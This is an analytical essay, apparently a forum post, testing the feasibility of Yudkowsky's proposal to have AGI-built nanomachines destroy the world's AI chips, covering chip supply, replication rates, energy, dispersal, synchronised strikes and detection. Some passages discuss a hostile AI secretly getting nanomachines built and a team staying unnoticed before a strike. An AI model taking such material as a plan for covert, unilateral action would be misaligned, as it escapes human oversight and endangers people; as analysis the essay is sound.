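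The last substitute is to spread the calculation over many separate machines. One reader mentioned SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. That work was easy to divide because each computer could analyse its own piece without data from the others. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and a home internet connection is thousands of times slower than the links inside a rack.

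Researchers have partly solved this problem by having each group of chips train its own copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally combining the results. Developers have used this method to train models with billions of parameters over ordinary internet connections, but on far fewer chips than a frontier run uses. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, suits scattered machines even better because they can make the attempts separately.

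Under Yudkowsky's limit of four, a 100-day training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 36,000 permitted clusters of four H100s each, cooperating over the internet. Nobody has demonstrated anything on that scale, and it would be difficult to hide from machines that were already searching for it. But if the methods kept improving, a rule about single sites would not be enough, and the machines would also have to monitor communication between sites.

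### Designing chips to fool the machines

One reader expected chip designers to respond to the ban by studying which features the machines use to tell a forbidden GPU from a permitted CPU, and then designing an AI chip that passes as a CPU. Because the machines would be everywhere, an engineer could easily test this by building chips that differ in one feature each, leaving them outside and seeing which ones melt. The reader concluded that a rule able to withstand such countermeasures might have to cover many more of today's chips.

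US export controls provide a real example. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, using a limit that combined computing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia began shipping the A800, a version of the A100 that complied, in the same month, followed by the H800. According to Epoch AI, these chips had the same computing power as the A100 and H100, because Nvidia had slowed only the connections. The government banned both in October 2023 under a new limit. By February 2024 Nvidia was selling the H20, which complied because it had only about 15% of an H100's computing power. The government restricted the H20 too in April 2025, but later loosened the rules.

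Nvidia could design its chips around the government's rules because they were published, an advantage a future evader would lack. It also needed only a few months for each new product because it was modifying existing designs. A chip that did the work of an accelerator while looking like a CPU down to its circuits would take longer to develop. It would probably also perform worse, because accelerators get their speed from large blocks of identical arithmetic units with very fast memory next to them, and these features also make them recognisable.

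Someone in the thread replied that the team might well need further moves to keep the ban in force, but would be able to make them. This seems right about capability, since anyone who could deploy these machines worldwide could presumably give them new instructions faster than a company could design and manufacture a new chip. Updating the machines to target a new chip might take days, while the export controls took a year to catch up with the A800.

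But each correction that catches a disguised chip also brings the rule closer to covering the ordinary chips it imitates, so more of those are melted by mistake. If the team has to keep finding new evasions and updating the rule, melting the GPUs is no longer a single instruction that an AI can finish. A person or an AI has to exercise judgement for as long as the ban lasts.

### How quickly the fabs would replace the chips

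Suppose the machines melt every AI chip in the world in one night, then stop working, leaving the fabs untouched. At the late 2025 rate of about 4 million H100 equivalents a quarter, the fabs would make about 308,000 a week. If production doubled over the following nine months, as the trend suggests, the rate in the third quarter of 2026 was about 615,000 a week.

| What the new chips would equip | H100 equivalents | Weeks at the late 2025 rate | Weeks at the estimated rate for mid-2026 |
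|---|---|---|---|
| A run the size of Grok 4's, in 100 days | 145,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A run five times larger, in 100 days | 725,000 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| A data center the size of Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| The world's whole stock at the end of 2025 | 20,000,000 | 65 | 33 |

About three days of the world's AI chip production in late 2025 would have equipped a training run as large as the biggest one known. If the nanomachines melted only GPUs, it would hardly matter whether the GPU fabs survived, because one week of Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 would have been enough for such a run.

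Several things would slow this down. The training run needs servers, cables and switches as well as chips, and melting a chip would probably ruin the server around it. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to bring delivered hardware into use, although by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. Some chipmakers use GPUs to calculate the patterns they print on silicon, so their production might suffer for a while. Every other customer would want the new chips too. But the buildings, power lines and cooling systems would still be there, and a government that considered this urgent could put its own project at the front of the queue. With a week for the chips, three months for installation and 100 days for training, the first new frontier model could be ready in less than seven months.

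The delay for the industry as a whole would be similar. When production doubles every nine months, fabs make about as many chips in the next nine months as they have made in total up to that point. A single raid would therefore set the world's stock back by roughly nine months if production kept growing at that pace, or by a little over a year if production stopped growing and held steady. Yudkowsky expects a period in which only a few groups have AGI, and a nine-month delay would prolong that period but not change how it ends.

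### Why destroying every fab once would not be enough either

The nuclear strike on the fabs that a reader proposed to Yudkowsky has the opposite gap, because it would stop production but leave all the existing chips. Production would be very hard to restore, because the industry depends on a handful of suppliers. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the high-speed memory these chips use, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. If the attackers destroyed these firms' factories and killed many of their engineers, rebuilding could plausibly take a decade or more.

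In the meantime, the 20 million H100 equivalents already sold could support more than 130 simultaneous runs the size of Grok 4's. Algorithms would also keep improving. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every 16 months, as in the estimate from the thread, it would fall about 13-fold in five years and 180-fold in ten. A run that took 145,000 H100s at the time of the strike would take about 11,000 after five years and 800 after ten. This is why Yudkowsky can say that old GPU farms might eventually be able to run an AGI.

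His time scale of a generation is less convincing for this part of the argument, because Epoch AI expects an AI chip to last only three to six years. Owners retire many chips because better ones appear, and would keep them longer if there were no replacements. Still, most of the old farms would probably break down long before a generation had passed. They would be most dangerous in the first ten years, and after that the rebuilt fabs would be the main problem.

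Melting the chips and destroying the fabs together would remove the existing supply and prevent its replacement for a time. It would also do much more harm, since the same fabs supply chips for phones, cars and medical equipment. But people would still know how to rebuild the fabs, which is why Yudkowsky's fuller version adds an indefinite ban on new systems. With the ban, the fabs could keep making chips for other uses, and it would matter little whether rebuilding took seven months or twenty years.

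A standing ban might also need much less melting than the production figures suggest. After a single raid, companies would have good reason to order replacements. But an H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out, and few companies would pay for a second cluster if they expected the machines to melt each new one within days. The fabs would soon lose most of their customers for AI chips. The machines would then mainly have to deal with governments and other buyers willing to lose a great deal of money while they looked for a way around the ban.

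## Designing and manufacturing the machines

To enforce a worldwide ban, the machines would have to reach AI chips, distinguish them from other electronics and destroy them. There would have to be enough machines to keep doing this for years. Yudkowsky has not published a design. Bacteria are the obvious comparison because they are the only things of about this size that copy themselves. A typical bacterium weighs about 10^-15 kg (a trillionth of a gram), and the calculations below assume the same mass for each machine.

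### What each machine would need

| Requirement | What bacteria can do | What no known bacterium does |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Divide every 15 to 20 minutes in ideal conditions | Divide on clean, dry metal |
| Power source | Live on sunlight, sugar, or even iron and hydrogen | Match the power of published nanomachine designs |
| Movement | Swim with rotary motors, and drift on the wind | Fly under its own power |
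| Sensing | Detect chemicals, light, heat and magnetic fields | Recognise a type of chip |
| Computation | Switch genes on and off in response to several signals | Run a long program |
| Communication | Exchange chemical signals with neighbours | Receive a new instruction from another continent |
| Damaging a chip | Corrode some metals over months or years | Quickly destroy one selected component |
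| Limit on copying | Stop when a nutrient runs out | Stop reliably at a set number of copies |

Bacteria are proof that something this small can copy itself, find energy and move, but they are much weaker evidence that it could recognise a chip and apply a rule to it. No single species has all the abilities in the middle column, and each ability takes up space and energy that a cell could use for something else.

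The comparison of power comes from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), which is about how fast runaway nanomachines could consume all life on Earth. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Freitas estimates that living things typically run on 100 to a million watts per cubic metre of their own volume, while nanomachine designs need 100,000 to a billion.

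According to Freitas and Merkle, one of Drexler's designs is a tube containing a robotic arm and a computer, which reads the arm's instructions from a tape that fills most of the interior. The alternative is to broadcast the instructions from outside, so that the machines stop copying themselves when the transmission stops. Broadcasting would also let the team send new targeting rules, but the signal would have to reach every machine, and an opponent could jam it.

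Freitas and Merkle also discuss systems that deliberately lack something they need for copying, so that they can't multiply without outside help. A machine that has to multiply in the open air must already have, or be able to find there, nearly everything it needs. Its limit on copying would also have to be extremely reliable. Making 10^18 machines takes about 10^18 copies, so a limit that failed once in a trillion copies would fail about a million times.

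### Why the example assumes self-replication

A single machine could not build the others by itself. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* estimates that one machine would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product, even at a million atoms a second. Making a useful quantity therefore requires an enormous number of machines working at once. Self-replication is one way to get them, since the number of machines doubles with every round of copying.

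A tonne is 10^18 times the mass of one machine. Since 2^60 is about 1.15 × 10^18, going from one machine to a tonne of them takes 60 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Where the figure comes from | From one machine to a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | Freitas's minimum for the simplest replicator | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 seconds | Drexler's estimate for a molecular manufacturing system | 17 hours |
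| 20 minutes | Fast-growing bacteria | 20 hours |
| 1 hour | Illustration | 2.5 days |
| 1 day | A slower design that Freitas and Merkle describe | 2 months |

A tonne of machines would be about 2,000 for every square metre of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, but needing more would hardly affect the schedule. A thousand tonnes would take only ten more doublings, and starting with a million machines instead of one would save twenty, so the time per doubling matters much more.

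Real growth would be slower than these figures suggest. As Freitas and Merkle point out, machines would wear out or suffer damage. If a tenth of them failed in every cycle, the population would grow 1.8-fold per cycle instead of doubling, and would need 71 cycles to reach a tonne. If half failed, it would not grow. Growth also stops being exponential when only the machines at the edge of a colony can find materials.

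A factory could contain all the replicating equipment and produce machines that cannot copy themselves. Freitas proposes such a fleet to clean runaway nanomachines out of the air. The fleet would weigh 88,000 tonnes and be launched from a million sites, about one per town, with 88 kg released at each. In Yudkowsky's version, the machines replicate in the open air, which makes them harder to design and control. But this suits a permanent ban, because the machines could replace their own losses without a factory that a hostile government could bomb.

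### Published estimates of speed, energy and heat

Most of the numbers in this debate go back to *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book. Freitas takes many of his assumptions from it, including an arm of 4 million atoms whose tip moves at one centimetre a second. The tip travels 10 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) for each operation, so it can perform a million operations a second. Freitas estimates that the simplest independent replicator would need two such arms and a small computer, about 70 million atoms in all, and could copy itself in around 100 seconds. Moving the arms a hundred times faster might reduce this to one second, but the machine would get hot and make more mistakes, and he considers one second "probably unachievable".

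A machine of 10^-15 kg would be about 600 times heavier than that replicator. The extra mass would leave room for sensors, motors and something to destroy chips with, but the machine would take longer to copy. It would contain roughly 40 billion atoms, and one arm placing them individually at full speed would take eleven hours. To copy itself in an hour, the machine would need about eleven arms working at once.

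The slower design in the table performs about 200 operations a second, or 17 million a day, so it could not build a machine of 40 billion atoms in a day unless it worked with large, ready-made pieces. Freitas and Merkle add that the design includes no method for separating the new machine from its parent without disturbing the parent's interior.

Szabo (1994) criticised *Nanosystems* for estimating copying times largely from how freely and how fast the arms can move. He cited Tim May's complaint that such estimates only vaguely specify the "operations" involved. The criticism seems fair, because an arm's speed sets only a minimum time for copying. A real machine would also have to supply the arm with the right molecules, check the results and correct errors.

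Energy would not be a serious obstacle to making a tonne of nanomachines. Freitas, following Drexler, assumes that building a kilogram of them uses about 100 megajoules, about five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. A tonne would then take 10^11 joules, which a gigawatt data center uses in less than two minutes. For their own first-generation assembler, Freitas and Merkle calculate 40 to 150 times as much energy per kilogram, so a tonne would still take only a few hours of the data center's power.

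Outdoors, however, each machine would have to collect its own energy. Freitas calculates that an airborne machine with a radius of one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) would need 3 to 15 hours of sunlight to make a copy, if it turned 10% of the light into useful work. Collecting enough carbon dioxide from the air would take about 3.4 hours. Both times are proportional to the radius, so a machine of 10^-15 kg, with a radius of about half a micrometre, would need 1.5 to 7 hours of light per copy. With twelve hours of light a day, 60 doublings would take one to five weeks, so the 2.5-day figure is optimistic for machines powered by sunlight.

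A shortage of materials could slow copying further. Drexler's designs use eight elements, but air has useful amounts of only four: carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. These make up 91% of one of the three components that Freitas examined but less than 40% of the other two, which are more than half silicon. Machines on the ground could get silicon from rock, but waiting for sulphur might make copying take up to 41 times as long. Freitas thinks a replicator made almost entirely of the four elements in air is theoretically possible but would be very difficult to build. Living things face similar shortages. The LessWrong essay *grey goo is unlikely* notes that a lack of iron often limits the growth of some algae and bacteria.

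Machines in the open air would also have to survive sunlight, because ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds. Freitas calculates that an airborne replicator would need a graphite shield about 215 nanometres thick to last through 64 rounds of copying. Its working core would have a radius of 59 nanometres, so the shield would make up about 99% of its volume. The whole replicator would still weigh less than a fifth of the 10^-15 kg assumed here.

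Waste heat sets the limit in Freitas's main scenario, where the machines convert all living matter into copies of themselves. Without this limit, machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds could finish in about two hours. But the last round of copying would release an enormous amount of heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The last round must therefore take at least

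t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

where E is the heat released, R the Earth's radius, T the temperature that the surface may reach and P the power arriving from the Sun. The Stefan-Boltzmann constant σ and the emissivity ε determine how much a surface radiates at a given temperature. With 5 × 10^15 kg of living matter and 100 megajoules per kilogram, E is 5 × 10^23 joules. If the Earth may warm by only about 4°C, it can radiate about 10^16 watts more than it receives from the Sun. Dividing the first number by the second gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months.

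Peter McCluskey objected that the machines could cut living things into pieces without fully converting them, which would do equivalent damage before releasing most of the heat. More generally, Freitas's calculation depends on how much material the machines convert, and melting the GPUs would require converting far less. In his example, heat starts to slow replication when the machines weigh about 50 million tonnes in total. A tonne or even a thousand tonnes of machines would be far below that, so his 20-month figure can't be used to estimate how long the GPU melters would take.

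### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

All these estimates assume that a machine can build things by pushing molecules together. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon), did not believe it could. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents his exchange of letters with Drexler.

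Smalley had made two objections, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He argued that an assembler would have to hold several atoms in place at once to control a chemical reaction. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would bring together whole reactive molecules, whose existing bonds would hold their atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers.

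Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but said that they work only in water. A machine that depended on them could not make anything unstable in water, and he listed silicon, steel, copper, aluminium and titanium among the materials that biology cannot produce. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would carry the molecules to the right positions and keep them away from anything else they might react with. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by other methods. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short". To get the right reaction, he argued, the arm would need something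 much like an enzyme at its tip, and therefore a liquid to work in.

Drexler had the better argument about water. Industry grows diamond from hot gas, so controlled chemistry doesn't always need a liquid. In a 2004 letter reproduced by the Foresight Institute, an organisation he co-founded, he said he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim that water is essential. But Smalley's point about the short list of reactions was more serious, because a general-purpose assembler needs many reliable reactions. The two men could not settle by letter how many such reactions exist.

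Drexler also told Smalley that his nanofactories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". He was defending a desktop machine that receives prepared materials in a controlled environment, whereas Yudkowsky's example requires machines that find their own materials outdoors, in rain and dust. Even if Drexler is right about the factory, that doesn't show that the outdoor machines would work, although a working factory would be a good place to develop them.

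### Attempts to build with diamond

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked into what happened when researchers tried to carry out Drexler's plan. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale. The title refers to Yudkowsky's name for the machines that a hostile AI might build, and "diamondoid" means stiff, diamond-like material.

Freitas and Merkle led the main attempt, the Nanofactory Collaboration, from the early 2000s. They planned to place atoms on a diamond surface, build complex structures, and then run many such processes in parallel. They hoped to complete these steps by 2023 and expected commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the project's list was theoretical or computational.

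One of these studies simulated a tool for placing two carbon atoms on diamond. The atoms attached easily to the surface, but the tool tended to pull them off again when it withdrew. One version of the tool failed four times out of five and another failed every time. This is close to Smalley's "sticky fingers", although it involves a single tool. The study also found that two tools would stick together if they touched, which would be a serious problem in a factory with trillions of them. A later simulation by the collaboration found that the better tool worked every time, but titotal doubts this result.

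Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had earlier criticised Drexler's ideas in detail, led the only experimental group in the collaboration. His team gave up on diamond after ten months. Atoms on a diamond surface are extremely difficult to image, so the team could not have told whether it had put any in the right place. It moved to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch with the tip of a probe. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without depositing any carbon atoms on diamond.

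titotal concludes that at the current rate of research, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away, if it is possible at all. The number is a guess, as titotal makes clear. The evidence behind it comes largely from one small project, which had less money than it wanted and concentrated on diamond. One reader replied that two or three private companies were still pursuing the idea. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* likewise calls the last 30 years of progress mixed, though it notes that computers and rockets also had theoretical foundations decades before anyone built a working one. The failure with diamond shows that designers can overlook basic practical problems for years, but it doesn't rule out other materials.

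### Yudkowsky's lower bound

Yudkowsky answers such doubts by arguing that known physics and biology set a lower bound on what is attainable. Bacteria show that tiny machines can multiply using ordinary materials, and Drexler's calculations indicate that stronger and faster ones are physically possible. He argues that a superintelligent AI could build machines at least this capable, and might find something better that no human has thought of.

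The biological part of this bound is secure because bacteria exist. The part that relies on Drexler is less secure, as Yudkowsky has acknowledged. In an early essay, *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, he defended Drexler against the charge of pseudoscience. He argued that someone who says a simulated molecular gear would not work must either find a flaw in the simulation or dispute the laws of physics. But he also wrote that nobody had calculated the behaviour of a whole nanofactory atom by atom, and that its possibility was "merely a best guess".

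Supporters of the lower bound argue that nature lacks diamond-like machines because evolution proceeds by small changes. Each change has to leave a working organism, so evolution may never reach designs that need many new parts at once. Critics reply that living things also benefit from softness. A protein is a chain of strong bonds, but much weaker forces hold it in its folded shape, so it can bend around the molecules it works on. Diamond is stronger, but its stiffness may be a disadvantage for this kind of chemistry.

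The GPU melter would need a bacterium's ability to live off its surroundings, together with the computing power and toughness of Drexler's machines. Neither bacteria nor *Nanosystems* shows that one machine can have both. Such a machine may still be possible, but the lower bound is less certain for it than for bacteria or Drexler's machines.

### How much experiment the design would need

Even if the machines are physically possible, an AI might not be able to design them by thought alone. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an AI of any intelligence would lack the necessary data. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works first time because other people have already tested every component. No catalogue of tested nanomachine parts exists, so the AI would have to order experiments from good laboratories, build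 prototypes and learn from their failures.

Physicists know the laws that govern atoms, but exact calculations are far too slow to simulate anything as large as a nanomachine. Even approximate ones can take a supercomputer days or weeks, according to titotal. Readers of the LessWrong essay answered that the AI would need detailed simulations only for its machines' basic parts. It could then combine those parts using simpler rules, as chip designers do with transistors, and leave safety margins for whatever it did not know.

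One commenter in the thread compared the argument to earlier doubts about protein folding. The commenter recalled people claiming in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not work out a protein's shape from its sequence. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that is far from superintelligent, has since predicted the shapes of most natural proteins well. The commenter added that a designer of nanomachines would have an easier task, because it could choose proteins that fold especially predictably.

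This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what an AI could never calculate. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large database of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and no similar database exists for nanomachines. Its predictions also contain errors, as another commenter pointed out, and these add up across many parts. If a machine had 1,000 new parts and the AI had a 99% chance of getting each one right, the chance that all of them worked would be about 1 in 23,000. At 99.9% per part, it would be 37%. An AI could improve the odds with spare parts and fault-tolerant designs, but the quickest way to find a bad part is usually to test it.

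The essay is mainly about a hostile AI that has to get its nanomachines built without anyone noticing. The team in Yudkowsky's example would be in a much better position, because it could give its AI access to laboratories and willing staff. The main limit on its experiments would be time. Yudkowsky told Ngo that AGI would be limited to a few groups for three months to two years. If each round of design and testing took two weeks, the team could complete between 6 and 52 rounds, with many experiments in each. That might be enough to fix a nearly correct design, but hardly enough to repeat decades of basic research.

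AI has already reduced the number of experiments that protein designers need to run. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that about one in six of the antibodies its model designed attached to their targets, so a laboratory could test about twenty candidates instead of thousands. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington designed enzymes from scratch for a reaction with several steps. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 produced working viruses.

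These results are still a long way from a free-living machine. Antibodies and enzymes each do one job, usually in water. The viruses were variations on a natural one with only 11 genes, and they cannot copy themselves without a bacterium's ribosomes and energy. Even the simplest cell that people have made is a stripped-down version of a natural bacterium. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute, who reported it in 2016, did not know what 149 of its 473 genes did. The cell can grow only in a rich laboratory broth, and it cannot swim or make its own food.

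## Reaching every chip, disabling it and staying unnoticed

If the team released working machines outdoors, the machines would hardly fall at all because they are so small. A machine of 10^-15 kg would be about a micrometre across. Freitas calculates that a machine twice as wide would sink through still air at 240 micrometres a second. The speed varies with the square of the width, so the smaller machine would sink at about 60 micrometres a second, or 20 centimetres an hour. It would take more than six months to fall one kilometre, though rain would usually bring it down within a week or two, as it does natural dust.

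Outdoors, the machines would mostly go where the wind took them. Freitas assumes that a solar-powered machine could fly at about 0.1 metres a second, while the wind averages perhaps 10. He estimates that machines released from a single site would need at least 30 days to spread over the whole Earth. With 100 evenly spaced sites it would take three days, with 10,000 six hours, and with a million 40 minutes. These are minimum times, calculated as if the wind blew straight outwards from each site. Real winds go round in circles, and air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres.

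### Covering the land

Land covers about 1.5 × 10^14 square metres, so the lowest kilometre of air above it has a volume of about 1.5 × 10^17 cubic metres. Putting one machine in each cubic metre would take about 150 kg of machines.

| Air the machines fill | Machines per cubic metre | Total mass | Doublings from one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 100 metres over land | 1 | 15 kg | 54 |
| Lowest kilometre over land | 1 | 150 kg | 57 |
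| Lowest kilometre over land and sea | 1 | 510 kg | 59 |
| Lowest kilometre over land | 1,000 | 150 tonnes | 67 |

In the last row, the machines would be about as common as bacteria in outdoor air, for which Freitas cites counts of 179 to 1,083 per cubic metre. They would still amount to only about six lorryloads.

At Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, building 150 kg of machines would take 15 gigajoules, the energy in about 440 litres of petrol. If rain removed the whole fleet every week, replacing it would take about eight tonnes of machines a year. So neither the mass of the fleet nor the energy to build it is a serious obstacle. It is harder to make a machine that can find a particular object, work out what it is and do something to it.

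### From the open air to the chip

An outdoor density of one machine per cubic metre would leave few machines for each chip indoors. At that density, a server hall 100 metres long, 50 wide and 6 high would contain 30,000 machines, or three per chip if it housed 10,000 AI chips. The real number would be lower because buildings filter their air, although ordinary filters do not stop everything of this size. Freitas cites up to 500 bacteria per cubic metre indoors.

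In an air-cooled data hall, the fans would bring machines to the chips. A fan has to blow about 0.04 cubic metres of air a second over a chip to remove 700 watts if the air warms by 15°C. At one machine per cubic metre, about 140 would pass the chip in an hour. Most would be carried past without landing. A particle of this size diffuses only about two millimetres a day without a current or a motor, so a machine would need to fly to land on the chip. Liquid cooling, which newer AI servers increasingly use, moves much less air, and no air reaches a chip in sealed packaging.

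Energy would be a problem for a machine flying indoors. Pushing it through air at 0.1 metres a second takes less than two trillionths of a watt. Sunlight would supply several times that outdoors, but a server hall is usually dark. If a tenth of the machine's mass were sugar, and it burned the sugar without any waste, it could fly for about 16 minutes and cover some 95 metres. That might be enough to cross the hall once, but not to search it. To stay active for weeks, the machine would have to draw energy from its surroundings, such as from the temperature difference between a warm surface and the cooler air.

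The machine would then have to identify what it had landed on. A large AI chip is about 29,000 times as wide as the machine, which is roughly the ratio of a 50-kilometre-wide city to a person's height. The chip also sits under a heat sink or a metal plate, so the machine would at first detect only metal. Heat would be a poor guide, since ordinary processors get hot too. To identify the chip, many machines would probably have to examine different places and combine what they found. Drexler's billion-byte computer would be as big as the whole machine, so each machine would have room for only a small part of the map and the rules.

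Yudkowsky's rules about clusters are harder still, because inspecting one chip can't show how many others it works with. The machines would have to trace the connections. A bacterium swims at about 30 micrometres a second, and at that pace a machine would take almost ten days to follow a 25-metre cable. Flying would take about four minutes, but the cable may run through a wall or under a floor. The machines at the two ends would also need a way to share their findings. None of this is obviously impossible for a swarm with good sensors and short-range communication, but it makes the last few metres the hard part of the delivery.

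### What melting a chip would require

The energy to melt a piece of silicon is

Q = m × [c × (T₂ − T₁) + L]

where m is its mass, c the heat that warms one gram by one degree, T₁ the starting temperature, T₂ the melting point and L the heat that melts a gram already at that temperature. According to NVIDIA's technical description of the H100, its die (the piece of silicon inside the package) has an area of 814 square millimetres. If the die is as thick as a standard silicon wafer, 0.775 mm, it weighs about 1.47 grams.

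Silicon melts at 1,414°C. Warming a gram by one degree takes 0.705 joules near room temperature, and melting a gram takes another 1,788 joules. At those rates, warming an H100's die from 25°C to its melting point takes about 1.4 kilojoules and melting it takes 2.6, for a total of about 4.1. The true figure is nearer 4.5, because silicon absorbs more heat per degree as it gets hotter. The TechPowerUp graphics processor database lists the H100's maximum power as 700 watts. At full power, the chip uses enough energy to melt its die about every six seconds. It doesn't melt because the cooling system removes heat as fast as the chip produces it.

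Newer chips take more energy to melt. An article on the magazine service Readly (2024) explains that Blackwell joins two dies because chip-printing equipment cannot make a single die much larger than 800 square millimetres. Melting both would take 8 or 9 kilojoules.

These amounts of energy are large for a machine the size of a bacterium. If a tenth of its mass were sugar, it would carry 1.6 billionths of a joule. Melting one H100 die would take all the fuel of about 2.5 trillion machines, which would together weigh 2.5 grams, more than the silicon in the die. The 150-kilogram fleet would carry enough energy to melt about 60,000 dies, or 0.3% of the world's 20 million AI chips. To melt them all, the team would need about 50 tonnes of machines, concentrated at the chips instead of spread evenly through the air.

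The machines could avoid this problem, because a chip stops working long before it melts. Heating the die by 200°C takes only a twentieth of the energy needed to melt it, and would ruin the chip or the solder that connects it. Mechanical or chemical damage would take even less energy, since the wires and transistors are much smaller than the machine. One tiny flaw might not be enough, because NVIDIA sells the H100 with 132 of the full design's 144 processing blocks in use, so that a die with a few faulty blocks can still be sold. Even so, the machines would need to destroy only a minute part of the silicon.

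"Melt" is therefore best read as a figure of speech for permanent destruction. Yudkowsky switched from "melt" to "burn" between 2021 and 2022 without suggesting that he meant anything different. Literally melting the GPUs would increase the required mass more than 300-fold and make the machines much easier to notice, without helping the plan.

### Acting at the same moment

If each machine destroyed a chip as soon as it found one, the first failures would come weeks before the last machines were in place. Large operators monitor their chips continuously, so they would notice an unusual wave of failures within minutes, compare reports with other companies within hours, and perhaps examine a machine under a microscope within days. They could then switch off clusters, seal chips away and tell their governments before the remaining machines arrived.

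Freitas describes the same logic for a hypothetical attack on living things. The machines first spread and copy themselves as quietly as they can, then stop copying and only destroy. He argues that defenders should try to act during the first phase, when the machines have to hide and multiply at once and it takes less to disable a machine than to build another. Once the destruction starts, the defenders' only advantage is what they prepared beforehand. The team behind the GPU melters is therefore most exposed before the strike and has strong reason to keep the strike short.

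How short the delay must be depends on the version of the plan. In a single raid, any cluster that escapes is a lasting failure. Under Yudkowsky's indefinite ban, the machines could come back for a chip that somebody hid in time. A week's delay would then matter less for the chips than for the team, because the police could reach its building in an afternoon. Even so, a rival project with a nearly finished AGI might respond to a week's warning by starting it up without further testing, which the plan is supposed to prevent.

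Getting 10^17 machines to act together is difficult. If they carried clocks, the clocks would have to be accurate to about eight parts in a million for the machines to strike within the same minute after three months. A quartz watch is that accurate, but its crystal alone is about 3,000 times as long as the machine, and every new copy would have to get the correct time from the machine that built it. A timer also leaves the team no way to call off the strike if it discovers a mistake on the last day. Triggering the strike by broadcast would let the team cancel it, but somebody else could jam or imitate the signal. Chemical signals like those between bacteria might help the machines around one chip wait until enough had gathered, but they spread far too slowly to coordinate machines on different continents.

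Early failures would be hard to avoid entirely. If one machine in a trillion acted too soon, that would be about 150,000 machines. Requiring several machines to agree before any of them acts would prevent most of the damage. Some chips in a large cluster fail every day, so operators might dismiss a few extra failures as ordinary faults. The risk is that many early failures occur close together, for example because the heat in one building disrupts the machines' clocks.

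### What could reveal the machines early

Freitas recommends watching the Earth from satellites for unexplained warm spots. That makes sense against machines that convert whole forests, but it would be almost impossible to find a 150 kg fleet this way. If the fleet doubled every hour, the last round of copying would release about 7.5 gigajoules, an average of two megawatts. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, estimates that all human energy use in 1998 produced 1.2 × 10^13 watts of heat, about six million times the fleet's output. A single large data center gives off far more heat than the fleet would. Solar-powered machines would add practically nothing, because the sunlight they used would have warmed the ground anyway.

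People raised this objection as soon as Freitas's paper appeared. One correspondent thought that detectors were improving so fast that, with enough monitoring, the authorities would know the day of a release. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), a mailing-list reply, answered that any information is obtainable in principle with sufficient monitoring, so the claim is not very informative. If someone spread the first machines widely before they began to multiply, perhaps by aircraft as Freitas suggests, temperature readings would probably miss them. The arithmetic above supports the reply.

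Air samples are more likely to reveal the machines. With only one machine per cubic metre, among hundreds of bacteria and tens of millions of dust grains, nobody would find one by chance on a microscope slide. But a filter that had cleaned a thousand cubic metres of air would hold hundreds of machines, and a single one would prove that somebody had built them. People breathe about ten cubic metres of air a day, so everyone would inhale roughly ten machines in that time, and some would end up in medical samples. Freitas also notes that dust monitors in chip factories already register about ten particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre. The best instruments for detecting the machines are therefore in the factories that make the chips, though the air there is also the cleanest.

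A government could detect the nanomachines and still be unable to stop them. McCluskey disputed the suggestion in Freitas's paper that detection is the hardest part, comparing the problem to AIDS and wildfires. Doctors could identify HIV years before they could treat it. Freitas's proposed cleaning fleet could sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours, but only if somebody had already built it. A government that discovered GPU melters in 2026 would have no such fleet. It could still look for the team that made them, which would be the greater danger to the team.

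The people involved would probably be the greatest risk to secrecy, because building new kinds of machines takes suppliers, contractors, permits and staff. One sceptical LessWrong reader predicted that technicians would get drunk and boast about their work, and that competitors would offer them large salaries to leave. The reader also gave delivery times of 12 to 15 weeks for standard electronic parts, and over a year for some during the shortage of the early 2020s. If the team had only Yudkowsky's minimum of three months, its first order could take the whole time to arrive.

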